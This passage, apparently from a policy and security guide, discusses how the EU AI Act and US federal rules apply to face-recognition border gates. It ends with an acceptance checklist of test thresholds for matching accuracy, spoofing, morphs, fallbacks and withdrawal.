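Adding one database search can therefore change the legal status of the same camera and matcher. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that having an officer make the final decision doesn't reverse that change.

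The boundary is still unclear for some gates. The border control entry exempts the verification of travel documents, but the examples are checks on chips, inks and morphs, not comparisons of faces. Matching a face to a passport falls outside the biometrics entry, but a cautious agency would not assume that it is therefore exempt from the border control entry too. The draft also treats a gate that searches a criminal database as remote identification, yet it counts people who knowingly face a scanner to enter a fenced event as actively involved, even when the scanner compares them with a terrorism watchlist. A traveller at a gate seems just as involved.

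The guidelines are not law. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, and that supervisory authorities will use the Commission's interpretation as their starting point.

An article on Verfassungsblog objects that the Act treats biometric verification as a limited risk, although verification can also discriminate. Security is a similar reason to object, because a gate that only verifies faces has to withstand the same masks and morphs as one that also searches a database, and an impostor gains just as much by fooling it. An agency should hold both kinds of gate to the standard of Article 15, however the Act classifies them.

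The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. An agency buying gates now will probably still be using them when the duties apply, so it should ask for the evidence in the purchase contract.

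### What US border agencies must do

The US rules on photographing travellers deal more with who must take part than with how well the system must resist attack. US citizens can opt out but non-citizens cannot, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP issues rule to collect facial images and biometric information of noncitizens*. The opt-out protects citizens who object to face recognition, but it also lets an impostor with a stolen US passport avoid the matcher by asking, so the manual check has to be at least as good as the matcher.

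OMB, the White House budget office, sets general rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, which JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes as systems whose outputs materially affect rights, services or safety. Face matching that helps decide who may enter the country seems to fit that description. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them and provide human oversight. They must also have a plan to stop using a system that performs badly, and must abandon any system whose risk they cannot adequately reduce.

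Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace these duties through memoranda from both the Biden and Trump administrations. The Department of Homeland Security's own policy has proved less durable. Its 2023 Directive 026-11 set up a review process for face recognition and barred using it as the sole basis for civil enforcement. The directive disappeared from the department's website soon after 14 February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies*. Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* reports that the department could not tell a federal privacy board whether the directive was still official policy.

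That uncertainty affects security as well as civil liberties, because officers who are barred from relying on a match alone must look for other evidence. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarises a WIRED report that immigration officers had used the phone app Mobile Fortify 100,000 times, though it cannot reliably verify who people are. In February 2026, four members of Congress proposed a bill, endorsed by the privacy group EPIC (2026), to ban immigration officers from using face recognition at all. A border agency can write the rule against relying on a match alone into its own procedures, whatever Congress decides.

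### Acceptance checklist

Before the system goes live, the operator should be able to show written evidence for every line that applies. The numbers are starting points for systems that protect money or a border.

| Subject | Condition for going live |
|---|---|
| Threats | The threat model covers enrolment, sensor, data path, staff and fallback |
| Reference photographs | Staff take them in person, or the operator checks them for morphs and has enough reviewers for the alarms |
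| Matching | FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better for every group, at the live threshold and on the live cameras |
| Artefacts | At most 10 successes in 150 for each type, including types the vendor has not seen |
| Injection | No repeatable attack on the app, the website or the operator's own cameras |
| Worn patterns | At most 2 successes among 88 pairs of tester and target |
| Watchlist cameras | A minimum recognition rate, measured with volunteers who try to avoid recognition |
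| Voice | No access to money or records, and no unlocking of doors, on a voice alone |
| Whole system | Attack tests with every layer on and the full number of tries |
| False rejections | Staff can handle the combined total in the busiest hour |
| Limits on tries | Limits apply to accounts, devices and longer periods |
| Fallback | A non-biometric route that is no easier to defeat, tested with unannounced impostors |
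| Outages | The system refuses access when any component fails, and staff have rehearsed the manual procedure |
| Stored data | Templates and photographs are in separate stores, and callers never see exact scores |
| Updates | No change without notice and a retest, with the previous version available |
| Law | A written classification, reviewed whenever the operator adds a database or a new use |
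| Withdrawal | Written triggers, and a named person on duty who can switch the system off |
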